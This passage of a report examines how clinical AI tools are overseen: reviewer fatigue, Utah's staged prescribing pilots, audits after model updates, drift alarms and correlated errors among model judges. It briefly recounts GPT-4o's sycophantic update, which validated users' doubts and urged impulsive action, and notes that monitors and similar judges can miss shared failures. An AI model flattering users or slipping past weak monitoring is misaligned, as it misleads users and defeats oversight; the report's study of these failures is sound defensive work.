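Green's first claim does not hold for every kind of review. Reviewers removed most of the serious errors from speech-recognition notes, and even a reviewer who catches 39% of defects prevents some harm. But his claim about blame still holds if reviewers catch some errors and the organisation never finds out how often they fail. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. It seems reasonable to ask the same of a hospital, especially as EU law already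 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The hospital could add known errors to a set of test drafts, measure how many its doctors catch in normal working conditions, and publish the result.

### Ways to improve review

One way to counter automation bias is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer. Researchers call this and similar designs cognitive forcing, and Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced overreliance on AI. Having the doctor write the whole summary first would make the tool pointless, but she could list the medication changes and unfinished plans, from memory or from the notes, before comparing them with the draft. This would take a minute or two and direct her attention to what the draft might lack.

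A hospital could also ask the reviewer to check only selected drafts, but more carefully. Suppose software picks 200 of the better tool's 1,000 drafts, such as those for patients whose medicines changed, and these include four of the five serious errors. If the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 11% of her flags would be right instead of 3%, but she would catch only 2.4 errors on average instead of three, because one error never reaches her. She would catch more errors than by reviewing every draft only if the extra time per draft raised her hit rate above 75%. That is plausible when she has five times as long for each one, but the hospital would need to test it. It would also need to check a random sample of the other 800 drafts to learn what the selection misses.

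Reviewing fewer cases may even be safer if tired reviewers start approving everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse. When that number was 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw all 125 proposed actions, compared with 22% if she saw 72% of them. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one malicious request among many routine ones. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and the result follows from that assumption. The simulation supports putting some limit on reviewers' load, but a hospital could not use it to set that limit.

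For agents, approval by consequence would mean showing the doctor what an action will do. If the discharge tool displays only "send medication list to pharmacy", she has little to judge. A better screen would show that the list contains no blood thinner although the patient took one before admission, and link to both records. The evidence needed is often already available. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

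A person or a program still has to find that evidence. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would see no warning about the rest. A prominent summary could make the missed violations harder to catch if the reviewer takes the absence of a warning as proof of safety.

Requiring a person to approve every action also defeats the purpose of an agent that takes dozens of small steps an hour. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that people do more of the oversight before and after the agent acts. People would set the agent's rules and the conditions under which it must stop and ask, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. The hospital might, for example, require a doctor to confirm any list that omits a medicine the patient was taking on admission before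 the tool can send it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, found that software developers already oversee coding agents partly in this way, beginning when they configure the agent and plan its work.

Baum and colleagues also hold that whoever sets the rules must answer for the outcome, whether or not they were at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This partly answers Green's objection, since it moves responsibility from the doctor who clicks "approve" towards the people who decided what she would see. Their account is philosophical, and they have not tested whether such rules prevent more harm than approval does. Rules also fail in cases nobody anticipated, so they work best for dangers a hospital already knows about.

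### Utah's staged pilot

Utah is trying a form of oversight that loosens as experience grows. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. As Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physician review has three stages:

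- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a sample every week.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company runs for twelve months and says it is not a state endorsement of the technology.

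Suppose the physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions. By the 3/*n* rule for clean tests, the rate of bad prescriptions could still be as high as 3%, even if she catches every bad one. If she catches only some, the rate could be higher. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the rate for three hit rates. The lowest hit rate is roughly that of the physicians who reviewed drafted messages.

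| Clean reviews | She catches all bad prescriptions | She catches 60% | She catches a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

A hundred reviews with no mistakes found would therefore rule out a system that is wrong one time in ten. They would rule out one that is wrong one time in 25 only if the physician is very good at spotting mistakes. They would also provide little evidence about rare cases, such as an unusual skin disease that resembles acne, and the first patients to sign up may differ from later ones.

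The evidence would be stronger if the physician wrote her own prescription before she saw the AI's. Agreement would then mean more than a lack of objections, and the state could estimate how often the AI and a physician differ. Some differences would be harmless, because two physicians may reasonably choose different creams.

For mild skin treatments, a bound of a few per cent may be acceptable, and mistakes are often easy to reverse. The same numbers would be a poor basis for loosening review of blood thinners. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. According to Mondaq, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing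 Board sent a letter in April 2026 urging the state to suspend that pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in a 10% sample of renewals finds 6% of all errors, usually after the patient has the medicine. If 0.5% of renewals were wrong, she would find one error in roughly every 3,300 renewals, while about 16 others went undetected. A sample of that size can show that a system has become much worse, but it protects very few individual patients. The rest would have to depend on a pharmacist or notice the mistake themselves.

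## What happens to an audit when the model or the product changes?

An audit describes an application as it was when the auditors tested it. Utah's plan to relax review after 500 acne patients makes sense only if the system stays the same for later patients. An application built on another company's model can change several times a year, and the organisation that relies on the audit may learn of the changes late.

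### What can change

| Change | Example in the discharge tool | Who knows first |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model under the same name | Drafts become shorter overnight | The model provider |
| The provider retires the model | Requests to it fail after a set date | The model provider |
| The developer switches models | The records company moves to a cheaper one | The developer |
| The developer edits a component | A new system prompt limits drafts to one page | The developer |
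| The developer adds a tool | The application can send medication lists to pharmacies | The developer |
| Users find new uses | Doctors start drafting letters to insurers with it | The users |
| The inputs change | The hospital introduces a new type of note | The hospital |

The hospital starts only the last two of these changes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects problems of this kind from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Participants said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before staff start using them. Some also did not know which systems their staff were using, because staff use AI services on their personal accounts.

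### How fast models come and go

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a volunteer-maintained list. That averages one new version every six weeks. Each version has its own name, so a developer can keep using an older one until the provider retires it.

| Model | Release or version date | Last day or planned last day | Notice |
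|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months |

OpenAI sets a minimum notice of six months for retiring generally available models, yet it announced GPT-4o's retirement only three months ahead. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a minimum of 60 days. The companies' retirement dates apply to their own services, and some cloud companies that resell the models set different dates. A company can also remove a model from one product months before another. OpenAI removed o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026 but kept it available to developers until December.

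Researchers evaluated the Groningen discharge tool in April 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o. Nobody will be able to run the version they evaluated by early 2027, unless Microsoft's cloud service keeps GPT-4o available for longer.

The recommended replacement for a model can change during the notice period. An earlier version of OpenAI's list, quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on the company's developer forum, recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. The current list recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, which did not exist until 29 September. Developers who followed the newer recommendation had at most ten weeks to test that model before GPT-5's last day.

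Developers also have a financial reason to switch models before they have to. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that GPT-6 Astra matched the overall benchmark score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. It also found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

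Suppose each discharge draft needs 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At Astra's prices, a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would pay $5,000 a year for them. If a newer model could do the same work at 15% of that cost, switching would save the hospital about $4,250 a year. A records company that serves 500 such hospitals would save about $2.1 million a year, so it would have a strong reason to switch. But a hospital that wanted to check 299 of the new drafts against the full notes would need about 100 hours of clinicians' time, which would probably cost more than its $4,250 share of the saving.

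An equal overall score is also weak evidence of equal performance on a single task, because it averages results from many tests. A model could get better at mathematics, get worse at finding one instruction in a long record, and keep the same score. Some cheaper models score lower overall. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 cost about 50% and 80% less per task than the largest one but scored 55 and 51, compared with 59.

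### An update that lasted five days

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a new version under the same name. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI saw the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

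OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

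OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT. Whether the update could reach another company's product depended on which model name the product requested. The name "gpt-4o" pointed to a version from August 2024, according to *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a thread on the developer forum, so products that used it should have stayed the same. The name "chatgpt-4o-latest" pointed to whatever model ChatGPT was using at the time, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted. Products that used this name were exposed to the update, although it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the faulty version reached them. A month earlier, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had warned that building on this name was risky because the model behind it tended to change without warning.

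An auditor who tested such a product on 23 April and again on 30 April could have found no difference. OpenAI's release notes would not have helped much either, because the company expected the change to be subtle, did not announce it proactively and later admitted that the notes had lacked detail. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had previously said it lacked good research methods for tracking and describing small changes in a model's behaviour.

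### Fixing the version

The simplest protection against unexpected model changes is to request a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of a name that the provider can reassign to a newer model. The developer can then decide when to switch and test the new version first. A hospital that buys its tool from a records company cannot do this itself, but it can ask which version the tool uses and require notice before that version changes.

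A fixed version of a model is available only until its retirement date. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) see this as a break with older safety engineering. In aviation or rail, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and the argument largely holds until the next design change. When a third party updates or replaces the model, the system's owner no longer decides when the design changes.

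Fine-tuning makes the deadline harder to meet. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the base model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs on its self-serve platform. A developer with a fine-tuned model may therefore have to rebuild the product another way. Some developers can pay for dedicated access after a shutdown date. Others could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep indefinitely, but they would have to run it themselves and do without the provider's improvements.

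The rest of the application can still change when the model version is fixed. If the records company edits its retrieval software to skip another type of note, the same version of GPT-4o will produce different summaries.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The team keeps a fixed set of cases, runs them through the old and new versions, and compares the results case by case. OpenAI advises developers to do this with representative requests before they move live traffic to a replacement. The team has to save the old version's outputs before that version is shut down, because it cannot produce more afterwards. It should also keep its own copy of the cases. OpenAI scheduled its testing tool to shut down on 30 November 2026, so developers who stored their tests there had to move them.

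Suppose a team runs 300 past admissions through both versions of the discharge tool. The old version omits a medication change in six drafts and the new one in 12. Nine cases fail only with the new version, and three only with the old. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 cases where they differ would be equally likely to fail with either one, and a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time. So in a test of this size, even a doubling of the failure rate is weak evidence that the new version is worse. The nine new failures are still worth reading, because they may have something in common, such as very long records.

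Some of the differences will come from chance, which the team can measure by running the old version twice and counting how many cases change. Testers could previously reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but the latest version of Anthropic's interface, dated 21 October 2026, rejects that setting. Testers who use that version need to run each case several times instead.

Regression tests find only the faults that somebody thought to measure, as OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy showed. It also helps to have a few clinicians read pairs of old and new drafts without a checklist and report anything that seems odd. The team should treat the clinicians' doubts as a reason to investigate, even if the scores look good.

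### Recording what produced each draft

When a hospital finds a harmful summary, it needs to know which version of the tool wrote it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case. Several months after a health system introduces a tool that drafts visit notes, its safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, and many of the notes came from the tool. To find out whether the tool contributed to the delays, investigators need to know which version and prompt were active at each visit, how they had changed, and how often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits. In many organisations, this information is scattered across emails, settings and the supplier's documents.

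An audit trail is a single chronological record. For each draft discharge summary, it could contain the time, the model version, the system prompt and retrieval settings, a list of the notes the software fetched, and the doctor's edits. Ojewale and colleagues also want it to cover decisions. If a manager approves a new version or grants an exception to the usual tests, the trail should include her name, her reasons and any limits, such as use on a single ward. To protect privacy, the trail can hold codes and short summaries, with the patient's text stored separately under stricter access rules.

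The record also has to show whether anyone altered it later. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of text, and changing one letter gives a different code. Each entry in the trail contains a hash of its own contents combined with the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, an auditor who recalculates the hashes can find the first mismatch. A person who controls the whole file could still recalculate every hash or delete the newest entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest regularly storing the latest hash with an outside service, which would expose both.

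No single company can record the whole audit trail for the discharge tool, because each sees only its own part. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each company keep its own log and give the others signed references to particular entries, along with a few non-secret details. An auditor could then connect the logs without seeing trade secrets. They have built a small open-source program that records training runs, requests and approvals, which shows that such logging is feasible. They have not tested whether it helps investigators.

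They also stress that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If omissions rose the day after a prompt edit, the edit is an obvious possible cause, but a new group of doctors might have started the same week. Rerunning the affected cases with the old prompt would help determine whether the edit was responsible, provided the model is still available. Hacker and Holweg's proposal to rerun harmful requests on the original model also depends on that model being available. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks of retiring models. It has committed to preserving the models' weights, but for now outsiders cannot use them.

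### Checking whether it is still the same model

A developer can also test for unannounced changes. On the day of the audit, it sends the model a set of short questions many times and stores the answers. Later it sends the same questions again and compares how often each answer appears. Suppose the model answered "yes" to a borderline question in 350 of 500 attempts during the audit and in 300 of 500 a month later. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would appear by chance only about once in 1,000 comparisons.

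With 20 questions every week, however, the developer makes 1,040 comparisons a year, so it should expect about one false alarm a year at that threshold. For longer answers, it can use a permutation test. It first measures how much the old and new answers differ, for instance in length or vocabulary. It then mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the difference again, repeating this several thousand times. If hardly any random split gives a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

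A hospital usually has no direct access to the model, but it could do something similar by keeping, say, 20 fictional patient records in a test area and requesting summaries of them every week. This would also reveal changes to the prompt or the retrieval software. If the summaries changed, the hospital should run its regression tests, because the weekly check would not show whether the change was harmful. Unchanged summaries would not rule out an update, since it may affect only subjects that the records do not cover.

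### How long an alarm takes

If these checks miss a change, reviewers can detect it only from the drafts. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious omission and reviewers check 300 drafts a week, so they expect to find six failures. The standard deviation is √(300 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2.4, so an alarm set at 14 failures is roughly three standard deviations above the expected number. If nothing changes, there will be a false alarm about once in six years.

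If the failure rate doubles, reviewers will find an average of 12 failures a week, which is still below the alarm threshold of 14. The chance of finding 14 or more in a given week is 32%, so the alarm takes about three weeks to sound on average. One time in ten, it takes more than six weeks.

Reviewing 300 drafts a week is also demanding, because a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year produces only about 385. The table shows what happens when the hospital reviews fewer, again allowing 20 minutes per draft, and sets each alarm to give a false alert about once every five to seven years.

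| Drafts reviewed per week | Clinicians' time | Alarm at | Average delay after the failure rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 hours | 14 failures | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 33 hours | 7 failures | 9 weeks |
| 30 | 10 hours | 4 failures | 33 weeks |

OpenAI has recently released a Sol model every six weeks. At that pace, a developer who adopted each one would change models about five times during a 33-week delay. Even the three-week alarm would probably have missed an update that lasted five days, like the one in April 2025.

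A hospital can detect a rise in failures sooner with the same number of reviews. If it knows in advance when the model or product will change, it can save reviewers' time for the first week afterwards and check several hundred drafts then. It can also keep a running total of failures above the expected number, to detect a lasting increase sooner than it would by judging each week separately. Pooling results with other hospitals that use the same tool would help more.

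The calculation assumes that the 2% baseline is correct, but Rao and colleagues list setting a baseline among the unsolved problems of monitoring. A hospital that found six failures in its first 300 drafts could have a true rate between about 0.7% and 4.3%. If the true rate were 3%, the alarm at 14 would sound falsely about once every 14 weeks, and staff might learn to ignore it. A model judge could reduce the cost of review, but its provider can also update or retire it. The hospital then needs to keep the judge on a fixed version and compare the old judge with the new one before switching. Otherwise, if the new judge is stricter, the hospital may wrongly conclude that the discharge tool has got worse.

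### Which changes should lead to a new audit

Repeating the full audit after every edit would be so slow that developers would avoid useful repairs, but the results of an annual audit would describe an older product for long periods. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often to re-evaluate and whether to do so on a schedule or after particular events, and Rao and colleagues treat both as open questions. A sensible starting point for the discharge tool would be to match the response to the size of the change.

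| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A small edit to the system prompt | Regression tests |
| A new filter, or a change to retrieval | Regression tests, and clinicians compare old and new drafts |
| A new version of the model, or a different model | All the pre-release tests, and a short pilot with doctors |
| A tool that takes actions, a new use or a new group of patients | A new application audit |
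| An alarm with no recorded change | An investigation, with the tool suspended if patients are at risk |

A new use needs an audit even if the software stays the same, because the earlier auditors judged the tool's purpose and its effects on particular patients. When only one component changes, auditors may be able to re-check just the parts that depend on it.

Rules of this kind can miss a gradual increase in errors. Suppose ten successive updates each raise the rate of omissions by 0.2 percentage points, taking it from 2% to 4%. Detecting one of those steps reliably would take about 80,000 drafts from each version, so every update would pass a comparison with the one before it. Detecting the whole increase would take only about 1,100 drafts each from the first and last versions. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the one that the auditors examined, using the drafts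 it saved at the time of the audit.

Urgent repairs need an exception. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night, waiting for full testing would have left users with a faulty model for longer. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording such exceptions as time-limited waivers. For the discharge tool, the records company could make the repair at once, tell the hospitals the same day, and either complete the missing tests within a week or go back to the previous version.

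## Can one check cover many applications that share a model?

A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge summaries may well also use it to turn recorded visits into notes or write take-home instructions for patients. If the provider updates the model, the hospital has to check all of these tools again. Combining some of these checks would save time and might reveal faults too rare to notice in one tool. But tools that share a model can also share its mistakes, and a language model used to check their output may make the same mistakes.

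### Monitoring abilities instead of tasks

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose what they call capability-based monitoring. Hospitals would group their tools by the abilities they rely on, such as summarising or translating, and monitor each ability across all the tools that share a model and rely on that ability.

In their view, hospitals inherited task-by-task monitoring from single-purpose systems. A sepsis predictor becomes less accurate as the hospital's patients start to differ from those in its training data, so it makes sense to monitor each predictor for this decline. A general-purpose model has no such group of training patients. Its performance still varies, but because of factors such as new prompts, outdated medical knowledge or a different setting, whose effects are hard to predict.

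This argument shows that one familiar cause of decline no longer applies, but monitoring single tasks is still useful because a hospital needs to know whether its discharge summaries are right. The practical arguments for a shared check are stronger. A hospital may have hundreds of uses for a model and cannot review each one closely, and separate reviews can miss a weakness that causes only a few errors in each use.

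The published version, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), sorts ten abilities into three families.

| Family | Abilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content transformation | Summarisation, information extraction, classification, simplification, translation | Discharge summaries, billing codes, patient leaflets |
| Clinical knowledge | Clinical reasoning, information retrieval | Decision support, literature search |
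| Governance and meta-control | Factual and clinical alignment, safety and refusal guardrails, monitoring of language and tone | Model judges, filters |

The 2025 version listed eight abilities, and the team expects the list to keep growing. The groups also overlap. For example, discharge instructions for patients require both summarising and simplifying, so somebody has to decide which group an error in them belongs to.

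Model judges and other automatic measures screen outputs often and cheaply, and people review the cases they flag. People also have to check the judges from time to time. For hospitals with few resources, Kellogg and colleagues suggest that basic safety filters and manual review of a simple sample of summaries may be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends first running a judge in "silent mode", on real cases but without showing clinicians the results or letting the results affect care.

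### How pooling can reveal a shared fault

Kellogg and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imaginary hospital that uses a model for three summarisation tasks: accounts of hospital stays, notes from recorded visits, and discharge instructions. Reviewers find some information missing in each, but too little to stand out. The hospital then combines the results and discovers that errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It adds a step that shortens long inputs, which solves the problem in all three tools.

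The example is hypothetical, and the paper contains no data. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the method since. Duke University's health system would be a natural place for one, because its staff search and summarise patient records on a single platform, Scout. However, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers how staff used Scout and does not reassess its accuracy or examine patient outcomes.

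The example's statistical reasoning is still sound. Suppose reviewers check 400 outputs from each of the three tools. At the usual error rate of 1%, they expect four errors per tool, but they find eight in each.

| | Errors expected | Errors found | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool alone | 4 | 8 | about 5% |
| All three together | 12 | 24 | about 0.15% |

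A hospital with dozens of tools would often see one with eight errors by chance, so it could reasonably ignore each result on its own. The combined result would occur by chance only about once in 670 reviews.

Pooling also helps reviewers notice a rise in failures sooner. With the kind of weekly alarm described earlier, a hospital that reviews 30 outputs a week from one tool takes about 33 weeks to notice that a 2% failure rate has doubled. If the rate doubles in three such tools and the hospital pools their reviews, it takes about 14 weeks.

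The hospital cannot tell the cause from the total, so it has to look for what the errors have in common. Suppose 15 of the 24 errors came from the longest tenth of the inputs. The error rate would then be 12.5% for long inputs (15 of 120) and 0.8% for the rest (9 of 1,080), which would point clearly to length.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but tools in one hospital often process the same patients' records. One confusing record could cause an error in both the discharge summary and the discharge instructions. If the 24 errors came from only 12 patients, they would be much weaker evidence of a general fault. Reviewers can avoid this overlap by sampling different patients for each tool.

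### How pooling can hide a fault

Now suppose only the discharge tool gets worse, because its retrieval software has started to skip a type of note. Reviewers find ten errors in its 400 outputs and the usual four in each of the other tools. Ten or more errors in one tool would happen by chance about 0.8% of the time. The combined total is 18 errors against an expected 12. A total of 18 or more would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so a hospital that looked only at the total might dismiss it. The fault becomes harder to detect in the total as more healthy tools are included. With nine healthy tools, the total would be 46 against an expected 40, and 46 or more would happen by chance about 19% of the time.

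The hospital should therefore watch both the total and the separate counts. In the three-tool example, it could investigate whenever any one tool has at least 10 errors or the total reaches 22. That rule would catch both the long-input fault and the retrieval fault. If nothing had changed, the rule would give a false alarm in at most about 3% of reviews.

Tools may also seem to share a fault when they don't, or each may need a different repair. Kellogg and colleagues advise hospitals to confirm that the fault is in the model and not in the software around it. They also suggest keeping example inputs from every tool so staff can test whether a failure and its repair apply to all of them. Very risky uses, such as recommending treatment without human review, would still need their own monitoring.

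All this requires the hospital to know which tools use which model, and staff sometimes build private tools without telling anyone. The team recommends keeping a standard log of each use, labelled with the abilities it involves. Hospitals that kept such logs could compare errors without exchanging patient data. This would help small hospitals most, because they have the fewest outputs to review.

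### Tools that fail together

If a model overlooks a patient's blood thinner in a long record, it may leave the drug out of both the discharge summary and the patient's instructions. The patient would then have no reason to question the summary. His family doctor might also read the summary through software that runs on the same model. The documents would appear to confirm one another, although they all contain the same mistake.

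A bad update could also affect every tool at once. Kellogg and colleagues recommend backup plans for critical tasks and regular practice without AI, so that staff can take over when a hospital switches its tools off.

Using models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

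These figures show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Still, the results weaken the case for treating agreement between models as confirmation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

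Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of these applicants may have been poorly qualified, so the 20% is not an error rate. But if one firm's model wrongly rejects an applicant, another firm's model may make the same mistake.

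### When one check backs up another

Organisations often add a second check in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. How much it helps depends on how often the two checks miss the same errors. If they miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study models that check one another. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from shared weaknesses. For two checks that each miss 10% of errors, the overlap is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

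The arrangement of the checks also matters. If both checks examine every draft and either can stop it, an error gets through only when both miss it. In two-tier review, a person sees only the drafts that a judge has flagged, so an error gets through if either the judge or the person misses it.

| Correlation between misses | Errors missed when both check every draft | Errors missed when a person sees only flagged drafts |
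|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 10% |

Two-tier review therefore saves people's time but cannot catch more errors than the judge does. It is acceptable for tracking error rates if people also review a random sample of the outputs the judge passed, but it is a poor substitute for a doctor who reads every draft.

### Choosing a checker that makes different mistakes

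Model judges tend to be lenient towards models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model by how much their mistakes overlapped beyond chance. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The higher scores were partly deserved, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

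For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version with known answers, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These judges relied on their own knowledge, so a judge that can compare a draft with the patient's notes may be less vulnerable.

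Choosing a judge from another company may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using small programs that read each model's internal activity to tell whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of program it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

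The formula helps explain why. If two judges each miss 10% of errors, reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of errors that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second judge that misses only 5% lowers that share to 2.9%. A hospital should therefore care more about how accurate a judge is on its own summaries than about which company made it.

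Adding more judges also has limited value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of *k* judges is worth roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although people often disagree about such questions.

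The average correlation between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs predicted. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

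Asking a judge opposite questions can expose some of its mistakes without human review. A hospital could ask whether a draft includes every medication change and, separately, whether it leaves any out. A judge that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues applied this idea to pairs of models. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that the models' written answers shared. The remaining errors were consistent, so this check could not distinguish them from correct answers.

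Checks that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. Code that compares the patient's medicine list with the draft may miss an unusual abbreviation, but the draft's confident tone will not affect its result. Different methods still fail together if they depend on the same faulty input. If the retrieval software skips the note about the blood thinner, every judge that reads only the retrieved notes will miss the omission, whichever company trained it. At least one check therefore has to use the full record.

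### What an application store can check

A company that hosts many applications can test them all against the same rules. OpenAI runs a store of custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users build by giving one of its models instructions, documents and links to other services. OpenAI reviews these chatbots before publication. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested whether custom GPTs in the store followed OpenAI's rules in *Towards Safer Chatbots*.

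The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" and tested 782 custom GPTs. GPT-4o wrote five direct requests for each one, based on its public description, and judged the replies. A custom GPT failed if any reply broke the relevant rule. Overall, 58.7% failed, including 98.0% of the romantic group, about two-thirds of the academic group and 7.4% of the cybersecurity group. Because the researchers chose search words likely to turn up violations, these figures do not describe the store as a whole.

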